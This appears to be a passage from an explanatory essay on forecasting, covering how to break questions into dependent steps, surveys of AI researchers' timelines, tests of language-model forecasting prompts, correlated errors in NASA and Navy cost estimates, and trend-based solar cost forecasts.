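Trees and networks keep the forecaster's original list of steps and add links between them. A forecaster can also change the list so there are fewer links to judge.

### Rearranging the same steps

Suppose a company wants to sell a new kind of small nuclear reactor by 2035. It needs the regulator's approval, which a forecaster gives a 50% chance, and a utility willing to buy the first plant, which the forecaster gives a 60% chance. Treating the two as independent gives a 30% chance of both. But strong government support for nuclear power would make both more likely.

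One remedy is to start the breakdown with the shared driver, as a common-cause factor does. For example, government support might be equally likely to be strong or weak. With strong support, a design has an 80% chance of approval and, if approved, a 90% chance of finding a buyer. With weak support, those chances are 20% and 40%. The joint probability of approval and a buyer is the average of 72% and 8%, or 40%.

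The forecaster could instead merge the two steps and ask only whether the design will have both approval and a buyer by 2035. Earlier reactor designs give a rough record of how often that happens. Merging removes the need to estimate a conditional probability, but the forecast no longer shows which obstacle matters more.

Forecasters can also reorder the steps. A utility executive may know how often approved designs find buyers, while hardly anyone knows how often designs with buyers win approval, so approval should come first. If there are no such records, it makes sense to start with the least likely step, because the joint probability cannot exceed that step's own probability. The forecaster then only has to ask what could still go wrong if that step succeeded.

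| Breakdown | Calculation | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, then buyer | 50% × 80% | 40% |
| Buyer, then approval | 60% × 67% | 40% |
| Driver first | ½ × 80% × 90% + ½ × 20% × 40% | 40% |
| Merged | one estimate | 40% |
| Independence assumed | 50% × 60% | 30% |

The first four rows have to agree because they describe the same joint distribution. With A for approval, B for a buyer and D for the level of support:

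P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B) = Σ P(D) × P(A given D) × P(B given A and D)

Σ means the sum over the values of D. All exact breakdowns are equally correct, so a new one helps only if people can estimate its inputs more accurately.

If two exact breakdowns give different answers, the forecaster's judgments are inconsistent. Suppose the same forecaster starts with the buyer, at 60%, and gives approval a 50% chance if there is a buyer, for a combined 30%. They also gave approval a 50% chance before assuming a buyer, so this order treats the steps as independent. In the other order, they raised the chance of a buyer from 60% to 80% after assuming approval, for a combined 40%. The 10-point gap reveals a mistake years before the outcome is known, though it doesn't show which answer to change. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because a forecaster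 can overrate both steps and still be consistent. Five steps have 120 possible orders, but trying two or three is enough for a useful check.

### Two survey questions that overlap

Surveys of AI researchers show how large the inconsistency can be. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first, or very soon after it. The researchers put it decades later in every survey that asked:

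| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. The occupation group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who have just thought about the hardest job may give a later date for full automation, while people who read "every task" may picture typical ones. If so, breaking up the question would have caused the gap, but nobody has tested this explanation.

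Readers may also take the two questions to be about different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If professional analysts can misread the question, some respondents probably did too. Small changes of definition also matter. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, argues that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

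The form of the answer changed the dates too. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of machines doing every task at 34 years away, and the second put it at 17. Respondents also estimated how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks than to the 93 years for occupations.

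Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning such answers into a single curve requires judgment about how to fit each response and how to combine them. If the two questions get equal weight, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling the two questions is a reasonable hedge, but it only hides the inconsistency between their answers.

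The research group that runs this series did a newer survey, of 1,580 researchers, in 2024 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the respondents' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, as about 2054, and compares it with the AI-generated solution to one such problem that OpenAI published in September 2026. The later of two conflicting dates is therefore not automatically the safer one.

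The newest expert figures, from April and May 2026, avoid the split between tasks and occupations by using one definition that covers both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Readers can easily mistake this conditional date for the overall forecast. The total probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2058 on the experts' figures.

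### Does splitting a question improve accuracy?

In the best-known experiments, people estimate quantities, such as how much petrol a country burns in a year. A person can guess the total, or multiply guesses for the number of cars, the distance each travels and the fuel each uses per kilometre. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems from 280 people. Splitting the problem improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about. In other cases it often made the estimates worse.

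Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and each of three component guesses by a factor of two. If the three errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If they share a cause, the product is wrong by a factor of eight. For example, someone estimating a country's fuel use who thinks the country is richer than it is may overestimate the number of cars, the distance each travels and the fuel used per mile. Splitting the question gives a smaller error than the direct guess in both cases. But if the direct guess is typically wrong by only a factor of two, splitting gives a larger error in both cases, especially when the errors are shared.

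There is less evidence on forecasts. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found surprisingly little research from the previous 25 years on whether splitting a question into parts improves forecasts. One of the few controlled experiments found that people extended a data series more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. Another found a gain from judging several special events one at a time. According to the review, splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra judgments tire people out. As niplav notes, these experiments are very different from multiplying the probabilities of steps.

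niplav therefore tested that method on GPT-4, with 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In one condition, the model gave only a probability. In the other, it listed necessary steps, estimated each one given the earlier ones and multiplied. The average logarithmic score, where zero is perfect, improved from −0.439 to −0.206. niplav had been 75% confident of the opposite result. But the second condition also gave the model room to reason, and niplav thought it slightly more likely than not that a plain instruction to think step by step would do even better. The scoring may also have favoured the method. Only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes", so a method that pushes probabilities too low gets a reward for its bias.

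Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* and found no gain. They tested 37 additions to a basic prompt on four language models and 100 questions. The table shows the change in Brier score, so negative numbers are improvements. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
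|---|---|---|
| Split the event into parts | +0.007 | No |
| Split the time period | −0.008 | No |
| Estimate by multiplying rough quantities | +0.008 | No |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 | No |
| Reason in steps | −0.011 | No |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | Yes, worse |

The Bayesian prompt, the closest to explicit updating, also produced the forecasts furthest from 50%, by 20 percentage points on average compared with 13 for the basic prompt. But the questions were a poor test of splitting, because several were about whether a temperature or an interest rate would be higher a week later, which can't be usefully split into steps.

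*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions and newer models. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then read the results and gave a final probability without having to multiply the separate probabilities. With sub-questions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and this version scored better in 94.4% of resampled data sets, just short of the usual 95% threshold. Its probabilities matched the actual frequencies better but were slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that did not.

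Extra research could explain the whole gain, because the sub-questions brought in more evidence, collected two days later. A fair test would involve the same amount of research on the undivided question. All three tests with language models also used short-term questions on a mix of subjects, so they provide little evidence about chains of steps that take decades.

### Measured pass rates

When enough similar projects have been completed, a forecaster can calculate conditional probabilities from their results. Drug trials are a clear example because a drug enters each phase only after passing the one before it. For 2006–2015, the US biotechnology trade association BIO reported that 63.2% of drugs passed phase 1, 30.7% of those tested in phase 2 passed it, 58.1% passed phase 3 and 85.3% of applications won approval. Multiplying these rates gives a 9.6% chance that a drug entering phase 1 wins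 approval. The rates already reflect any links between the phases.

The rates are averages over very different drugs. The chance of approval from phase 1 was about 5% for cancer drugs and about 26% for blood disease drugs. The disease is a shared driver, so a forecast for a cancer drug should use the cancer rates. A narrower class fits the drug better but has fewer past cases.

### The slowest step

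Some steps run side by side, and the project is finished when the last one is. A new AI data centre needs a building, chips and a connection to the power grid. If the building takes 12 to 18 months, the chips 6 to 12 and the grid connection 24 to 48, the grid connection always finishes last and determines the opening date. The forecaster can then ignore how the other two steps depend on each other.

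Forecasting only the slowest component fails when the ranges overlap. If each of the three is equally likely to take any time from two to four years, the average finishing time is 3.5 years when they are independent and 3 years when they always take the same time. A forecaster who followed only one of them would say 3 years in both cases. The slowest step can also change, for example to the building if the power company speeds up its connections enough.

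### Forecasting the whole from its own trend

The last option is to extrapolate the outcome directly instead of splitting the question. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI models did text-based work tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The forecast doesn't estimate chips, algorithms and data separately, so if these have been rising together, the trend already includes their combined effect.

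The forecaster still has to choose a trend, as energy forecasters do when they decide whether to extend a technology's total cost or the cost of each component. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says he was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also hadn't fully seen that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

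A trend for the whole also can't show whether falling investment, a chip shortage or AI that speeds up its own development would break it, though each would have a different effect. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A line fitted to earlier data has no term for that feedback, so it could not have predicted the speed-up. Identifying the component did not ensure a good forecast either, since Lifland and colleagues had been forecasting the automation of AI research for some time and still called this much acceleration very unexpected.

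## How much does assuming independence narrow cost and schedule forecasts?

The cost estimate for a satellite or a warship is a sum of dozens or hundreds of items. NASA and the US Defense Department keep records of what finished projects cost, so analysts can compare the error from assuming independence with other reasons budgets go wrong.

### The spread of a sum

Suppose a project has n items, each with a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of items has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the total (its standard deviation squared) is the sum of the items' own variances, nσ², plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Taking the square root gives:

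standard deviation of the total = σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If a project has 100 cost items, each with standard deviation σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the total cost is σ√2,080, or about 45.6σ. Assuming independence gives σ√100, or 10σ, which is 78% too low. For example, if each item has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $3 million, the project costs $1 billion on average in both cases, but assuming independence reduces its standard deviation from $137 million to $30 million.

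The error grows as the analyst splits the project more finely. The table keeps the total at $1 billion and gives every item a standard deviation of 30% of its own mean:

| Number of items | Spread of total, independent | Spread of total, ρ = 0.2 | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | none |
| 10 | 9.5% | 15.9% | 40% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13.7% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 13.4% | 93% |

When each item has a spread of 30% and the correlation between items (ρ) is 0.2, the spread of the total cannot fall below 30% × √0.2, or 13.4%, because shared errors do not cancel. If the items are treated as independent, it keeps shrinking as more are added. In *Incorporating Psychological Influences in Probabilistic Cost Analysis*, Kujawski, Alvaro and Edwards call this a trap, because an analyst who ignores correlation could make any project look almost certain by splitting it into smaller items.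 They advise against analyses with hundreds of items. Including correlation does not fully fix the problem, since 100 items with ρ = 0.2 still give a total spread under 14%. If the whole project really has a spread of 30%, each of the 100 items needs a spread of about 66%.

The formula applies to schedules as well as costs. Ten consecutive stages, each with a standard deviation of four months, have a combined standard deviation of 13 months if they are independent and 30 months if ρ is 0.5. The formula also applies to the successive gaps in AI capability that the *AI 2027* forecast adds up, and to yearly errors in energy costs that persist from one year to the next.

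### Which links the analyst has to add

Cost models already include some links between components. Estimators often calculate the cost of systems engineering, the work of making the parts function together, as a share of hardware cost. Suppose hardware costs $100 million with a standard deviation of $30 million, and systems engineering costs 20% of the hardware cost. When the simulation draws a higher hardware cost, the systems engineering cost rises in proportion, so the total has a standard deviation of $36 million. Smart calls this functional correlation and says analysts should not assign the pair a further correlation. Doing so would count the link twice, as adding a copula to conditional probabilities does.

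Other links are missing from the model unless the analyst adds them. A wider missile has a more expensive structure and needs more heat-resistant coating, but a model that estimates the two costs separately leaves out this link. The analyst can make both costs depend on the missile's diameter or add a correlation between them.

Smart gives the example of a budget cut that stretches the schedule. This raises costs across the whole project, because engineers and test crews draw salaries for the extra months whichever part they work on. Kujawski and colleagues list other shared drivers, including technology maturity, design complexity, and the quality of staff and management. They also note that one problem can cause others.

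### Choosing ρ without data

Analysts rarely have enough records to measure the correlation (ρ) between, for example, the costs of a spacecraft's structure and its heat protection. Many use a default of 20%, which Smart credits to the cost analyst Steve Book. Book chose it from a graph of how much assuming independence understates the standard deviation of the total cost, picking the value where the curve flattens. With 100 items, the understatement rises steeply to 78% at ρ = 0.2, then slowly to 90% at ρ = 1.

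The graph shows only the error from assuming zero correlation, not the error from assuming 20% when the true correlation is higher. If the true correlation is 60%, a 100-item forecast that assumes 20% still understates the standard deviation by about 41%.

Smart therefore looked for the default that would give the smallest average error. He treated every true correlation from 0 to 1 as equally likely and measured the error in the total's standard deviation as a percentage. The answer depends heavily on whether that is a percentage of the true standard deviation or of the assumed one. The table shows the errors from assuming 40% for 100 items:

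| | Error as a share of the true figure | Error as a share of the assumed figure |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation is 0 | 537% | 84% |
| True correlation is 80% | 29% | 41% |
| Best default, for a very large number of items | 25% | 63% |

Dividing the error by the true figure makes the penalty for overestimating very large when the items are really independent, so the best default correlation is low. Dividing by the assumed figure caps the penalty for an overestimate at 100%, so the best default is high. If the analyst minimises the error in dollars, the best default is 50%. Smart thought the penalty for overestimating should not be so much larger than the penalty for underestimating, especially as analysts know that the correlation isn't zero.

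All three answers also assume that every correlation from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which no cost data support. If the range were 0 to 60% instead, the same reasoning would give defaults of 15%, 38% and 30%. Smart's method makes the choice explicit, but it cannot replace evidence about the actual correlations.

Experts are one possible source of such evidence. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) ran two experiments comparing six ways of eliciting a correlation. Asking people to state the correlation directly was more accurate than the other five methods and was not prone to mathematically inconsistent answers. This is surprising because a correlation is abstract, and many analysts would expect a question about probabilities to be easier.

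One possible reason is that probabilities change only slightly with correlation. If the structure costs more than its median, the chance that the heat protection does too is 56% at a correlation of 0.2 and 67% at 0.5, assuming the two costs follow a joint bell curve. An error of five percentage points in estimating this chance therefore shifts the implied correlation by about 0.15. The experiments needed quantities whose true correlation the researchers could calculate, so they are weaker evidence about items in a project that nobody has built.

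Nobody can ask experts for the correlation between every pair of items, because 100 items form 4,950 pairs. Kujawski and colleagues reduce the task to two correlations (ρ), one for items in the same subsystem and a lower one for items in different subsystems. The lower one has a large effect because most pairs cross subsystems. With ten subsystems of ten items each, 4,500 pairs do. If each item has a standard deviation of σ, and ρ is 0.5 within subsystems and zero between them, the standard deviation of the total is 23σ. Raising ρ between subsystems to 0.2 increases it to 48σ.

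As with a chain of steps, the analyst can report the forecast at several values of ρ. For the $1 billion project with 100 items, a bell curve gives these results:

| ρ | Standard deviation | Reserve above the mean for 90% confidence | Who suggests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 million | $38 million | Analysts who ignore correlation |
| 0.2 | $137 million | $175 million | Book |
| 0.3 | $166 million | $213 million | Kujawski and colleagues, low end |
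| 0.6 | $233 million | $299 million | Kujawski and colleagues, high end |
| 0.63 | $239 million | $306 million | Smart, error as a share of the assumed figure |
| 1 | $300 million | $384 million | Nobody, but it is the upper limit |

Raising the assumed correlation from 0 to 0.2 multiplies the reserve by 4.6, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.63 multiplies it by only 1.7. Including correlation at all therefore matters much more than the disputed choice of default value.

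### Final costs against the forecast curve

Cost analysts usually present a forecast as an S-curve, which shows the probability that a project will cost no more than a given amount. If the curves are sound, about one project in ten should cost more than its 90th percentile. Eight of the ten projects Smart checked exceeded that level, according to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Why are analysts complicit in cost and schedule growth?* (2020). He had seen the same pattern in schedules, where there are fewer records. His paper *Covered with Oil* (2011) also compared past risk analyses with final costs, found significant differences and proposed calibrating new forecasts to make them more realistic.

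Narrow curves alone are unlikely to explain why eight of the ten projects cost more than their 90th-percentile forecasts. If a forecast's median is right, a project has at most a 50% chance of exceeding the 90th percentile, however narrow the curve. The chance that eight or more of ten independent projects do so is then at most about 5%. The central estimates were probably too low as well. Ten projects are a small sample, though, and they may share a driver, such as one agency's habits.

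Larger datasets confirm that the central estimates are too low. If forecasts were only too narrow, the median overrun would be about zero. Prince and Smart, in *Being Certain About Uncertainty*, report a median overrun of 35% and a mean of 56% for NASA projects, measured from an early review of each project's requirements. Garvey, Flynn and colleagues (2012), in *Enhanced Scenario-Based Method for Cost Risk Analysis*, found a median of 18% and a mean of 36% for 50 US Navy programs, after adjusting for changes in the number of units bought.

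Program offices' cost S-curves are far too narrow. In *Reducing S-Curve Alchemy*, Andrews, Pincus and Flynn (2017) report that these offices often presented curves with a standard deviation of only 5% of the mean. Across 17 Navy ship programs at the same stage, the ratio of final cost to estimate had a standard deviation of 47% of its mean. Uncertainty about inflation alone would account for 9 to 11 percentage points.

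The Navy figures from Garvey and colleagues make it possible to compare the two faults. Suppose an office centres its curve on its own estimate with a spread of 5%, and final costs follow the skewed (lognormal) distribution that fits the 50 programs, with a spread of 51%. The table shows how many programs would exceed the forecast's 90th percentile after various corrections:

| Forecast curve | Programs above its 90th percentile |
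|---|---|
| Office's estimate, 5% spread | 61% |
| Office's estimate, 23% spread | 42% |
| Office's estimate, 51% spread | 19% |
| Median of the fitted distribution, 5% spread | 45% |
| Median and spread of the fitted distribution | 10% |

By this measure, the error in the spread matters more than the error in the median. Correcting only the spread reduces the share to 19%, while correcting only the median reduces it to 45%. But if the office corrected only the spread, it would still budget too little on average, because its curve would imply average growth of 12%, compared with 36% in the record.

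If an office's 5% curve came from 100 items treated as independent, setting ρ to 0.2 would widen the spread to 23%. Assuming independence could therefore explain much of the narrowness, but nobody appears to have checked how many of these curves assumed it. To explain the whole gap between 5% and 47%, ρ would have to be about 0.88.

Overconfidence about each item is another cause. Kujawski and colleagues cite experiments by Alpert and Raiffa, in which only 33% of true values fell inside the ranges that people expected to contain 50%. If the errors follow a bell curve, those ranges should have been about 1.6 times as wide. Andrews and colleagues also blame program offices for underestimating how hard it is to connect a weapon to related systems and how much testing and oversight cost.

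Correlation widens the range of a total less when the individual items have little uncertainty. Kujawski and colleagues simulated ten items that each had a standard deviation of about 11% of its mean. Moving from independence to perfect correlation tripled the standard deviation of the total, from $153,000 to $481,000 on a mean of $4.3 million, but raised the 90th percentile by only about 10%.

Correlation alone also doesn't explain how common extreme overruns are. Prince and Smart found that 12% to 15% of NASA and defense projects cost more than twice their estimate. In the $1 billion example, with a 30% spread for each item, the chance of the cost doubling is below 1% even if ρ is 1. The shape of the curve may also matter. Smart (2009) concluded from 40 missions that extreme overruns were more common than a lognormal curve predicts, but he later found that the lognormal closely fitted data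 from 112 missions.

### Why the central estimate is too low

Part of the optimism comes from adding up medians. Cost distributions have long right tails, so the median of each item is below its mean. In an example from Smart (2020), *The Quantitative Risk Management Imperative*, the sum of the medians of six items had only a 20% chance of covering the total cost. The error is largest when the items are independent, because their total then clusters around its mean. If the items always moved together, the sum of the medians would be the median of the total.

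Management can also make forecasts too optimistic. Prince describes a 1996 meeting at which NASA told its staff to show how the agency could build the telescope that became the James Webb Space Telescope for $1 billion. Its predecessor, Hubble, had cost more than $3.3 billion to develop, in 1996 dollars. The group's report called its costs "realistic and conservative". No assumed correlation (ρ) between component costs would have corrected that estimate. Prince and Smart conclude that extreme overruns are a failure of leadership, though they warn that it is easy to construct tidy explanations of past failures.

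Kujawski and colleagues describe another effect, "money allocated is money spent", which raises costs after the forecast is made. Managers seldom return what they save, but the project has to cover what they overspend. Suppose two items each cost 1 or 3 with equal chance, and each gets a budget of 2. If managers return their savings, the total averages 4. If they spend them, each item costs 2 or 3 and the total averages 5. An independent forecast is so narrow because savings on one item offset overruns on another, and this no longer happens when managers spend the savings. In the hypothetical engineering project that Kujawski's team analysed, the amount with a 50% chance of covering the total cost rose from $7.3 million to $8.1 million.

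Acquisition Talk objects to wider curves on similar grounds, saying that officials have to put one number in the budget and that a program will spend whatever it gets. An agency can partly avoid that spending by keeping the reserve out of the project manager's control. According to the National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017), NASA now holds the difference between the 50th and 70th percentiles as unallocated money, some of it above the project level.

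NASA sets budgets with a joint simulation of cost and schedule, and recommends a level at which the project has a 70% chance of meeting both. Choosing the 70th percentile of each separately would give a 49% chance of meeting both if cost and schedule were independent, and anywhere from 40% to 70% depending on how they are linked.

Prince and Smart report that 13 missions budgeted with the joint method overran by 24% on average, measured from the early requirements review, against 56% in the larger record. In a million random draws of 13 projects from that record, the average overrun was this low 3.8% of the time. A standard statistical test gave a p-value of 5.7%, and they called the result promising but inconclusive. The missions also had larger reserves and independent reviews, so the lower overruns may not be due to modelling the link between cost and schedule.

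A central reserve depends on projects not overrunning together, so the formula for the spread of a sum also applies here, with whole projects as the items. Twenty equal projects with a spread of 30% each have a combined spread of 6.7% if they are independent and 14.7% if each pair has a correlation of 0.2. Smart (2009) called the hope that overruns will cancel across a portfolio "a chimera".

Inflation is one driver that projects share. In the mid-1970s the Pentagon told its programs to assume inflation of 3% to 4% a year, but inflation passed 10% between 1978 and 1981. When Garvey and colleagues removed inflation from the Navy data, average cost growth fell from 36% to 23% and its spread fell from 51% to 36%.

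## How did energy forecasts that split up costs compare with simple trends?

Planners tend to underestimate the cost of satellites and warships, but forecasters of solar power made a larger error in the opposite direction. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar plants would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, the large models of energy, economy and climate behind many of the pathways in UN climate reports. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

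| Rate of decline | Cost in 2020 if the 2010 cost is 100 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% a year, the models' average | 77 |
| 6% a year, faster than any of the models | 54 |
| 10% a year, the trend in solar panel prices since 1980 | 35 |
| 15% a year, the outcome | 20 |

The 10% trend comes from Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). It covers only panels, which are one part of a solar plant. A forecast that extended the trend from 2010 would still have been too pessimistic, but much less so than the models' forecasts.

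Deployment forecasts missed too. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected world solar capacity to grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. As The Economist pointed out in 2024, the world passed that figure in 2016. It had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Some of the scenarios in the database for the UN's 2022 climate report have less solar capacity in 2040 than already operates today, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*

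Simple trends have a worse record on deployment than on cost. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond extended solar's growth trend and got 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. For contrast, they cited an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar's share of electricity rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 7% in 2024, so the IEA figure now looks too low. The trend was far too high, though, because electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential trend.

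Energy experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. The experts underestimated both how much nuclear costs would rise and how much the costs of a technology that was getting cheaper would fall, as if both would stay closer to their level at the time.

### The loop between cost and deployment

Cost and deployment are separate components of most energy forecasts, but each drives the other. Solar panels get cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience, and cheaper panels attract more buyers. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, describes only the first effect, with cost falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) puts that percentage at about 23% for solar panels,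 which means that a 1% rise in cumulative production lowers the cost by about 0.38%.

Suppose that policy alone would make deployment grow by 10% a year, that each 1% of growth in deployment cuts cost by 0.38%, and that each 1% fall in cost adds an illustrative 1.5% to demand. A forecaster who ignores buyers' response to price expects deployment to grow by 10% a year and cost to fall by 3.8%. With the response included, growth equals 10% plus 0.57 (1.5 × 0.38) times itself, which is 10% ÷ 0.43, or 23% a year, and cost falls by 8.8% a year. After ten years, the forecaster who ignores the response expects deployment to be 2.7 times its starting level and cost to be 68% of its starting level. The correct figures are about ten times and 41%.

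Ignoring feedback between two quantities shifts the central forecast of both, whereas ignoring correlation in a sum of costs does not. The two wrong forecasts also seem to confirm each other. For example, if solar is forecast to stay expensive, it seems reasonable to forecast that few people will buy it, and vice versa.

Government subsidies for installations raise deployment at once and lower later costs through production, while research funding can lower costs directly. Several causes therefore contribute to the relationship between cost and production in historical data. The effect of demand is easier to isolate in data from the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with price. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of that period which indicates that extra demand pushed costs down. The study also found that Wright's law and a plain exponential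 trend predicted about equally well.

Some integrated assessment models do include this feedback by letting costs fall with deployment. But Way and colleagues criticise modellers for also setting floors on solar's cost and caps on its growth rate, which the real figures later passed. Such limits stop the feedback when it would have the most effect.

### A trend tested on 53 technologies

Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond apply a general version of Moore's law to costs, which they expect to fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, at a rate that differs between technologies. They write it as a random walk with drift:

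log cost this year = log cost last year + trend + shock

A shock is permanent in this model. If a shortage makes panels 10% dearer, the forecast starts again from the higher price instead of expecting a return to the old line. The forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If the yearly shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, then:

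expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, which partly cancel. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and this error does not cancel, because the same wrong slope pushes every future year in the same direction. It is a shared error among components, with years as the components. When a forecaster uses five past changes to look 20 years ahead, the terms are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from the slope. (The forecaster also has to estimate K, which multiplies the whole expression by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 2 in this case.)

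Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they fitted the trend to the preceding five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but at every horizon the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

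They tested the explanation that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. The carry-over that best matched the errors, 0.63, implies a correlation of about 0.45 between successive yearly changes. Over long horizons, it widens the forecast range by about 38%. A statistical test did not reject this value but very strongly rejected independence.

For solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, their formula gives these forecasts for 2030, in 2013 dollars:

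| | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Median price per watt | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Range of two standard deviations either way | $0.03 to $0.69 | $0.02 to $1.18 |
| Chance that panels cost more than in 2013 | 1.3% | 5% |

The central forecast is the same in both columns because Farmer and Lafond used the simple trend for both. When they used the correlation to adjust the central forecast, its errors shrank by only a few percent. Accounting for dependence between years therefore hardly improves the central forecast, but it matters a great deal for estimating how wrong that forecast could be.

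Their method puts the median for 2023 at about $0.34 in 2020 dollars. The actual price was about $0.26, well inside the range with or without correlation, so it supports the trend but doesn't show which range is right.

The backtest has some weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using their whole records, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which costs would keep falling. When they estimated the carry-over separately for each technology, the average was only 0.25, so the 0.63 may also reflect other faults in the model, such as not allowing for trends that change. Their simulations also appear to draw each technology's shocks separately. Many of the 53 are chemicals, and an oil crisis would hit most of those at once, so the 6,391 forecasts are not all independent evidence.

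Simple trends were, if anything, a little optimistic across the whole set. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than they implied, though the difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. The integrated assessment models, by contrast, were very pessimistic about solar.

### Adding production data, and asking experts

If deployment drives cost, a forecaster who knows future production should do better than one who knows only the date. Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 of the technologies by using the production that actually followed in Wright's law. The resulting forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law, which uses only the date.

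This is because cumulative production grows very smoothly. When production grows by 10% a year, the yearly growth of the cumulative total varies only about 22% as much as the growth of production itself, so the total rises almost in step with time. For solar, cumulative production grew at about 32% a year. Multiplying that by 0.38 gives a fall in cost of 12.1% a year, exactly the rate of the time trend.

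The time trend therefore already includes the effect of deployment, but solar's growth can't continue for long at its historical rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that if it did, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. When they allow for slower growth, Wright's law gives a 2050 solar electricity cost of $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour, compared with $8 from the time trend.

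Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared both laws with expert forecasts. For six energy technologies, they checked forecasts made from various past years against costs in 2019. The statistical models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and the models' medians were closer to it. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think policy and market forces probably caused this by changing the whole energy sector.

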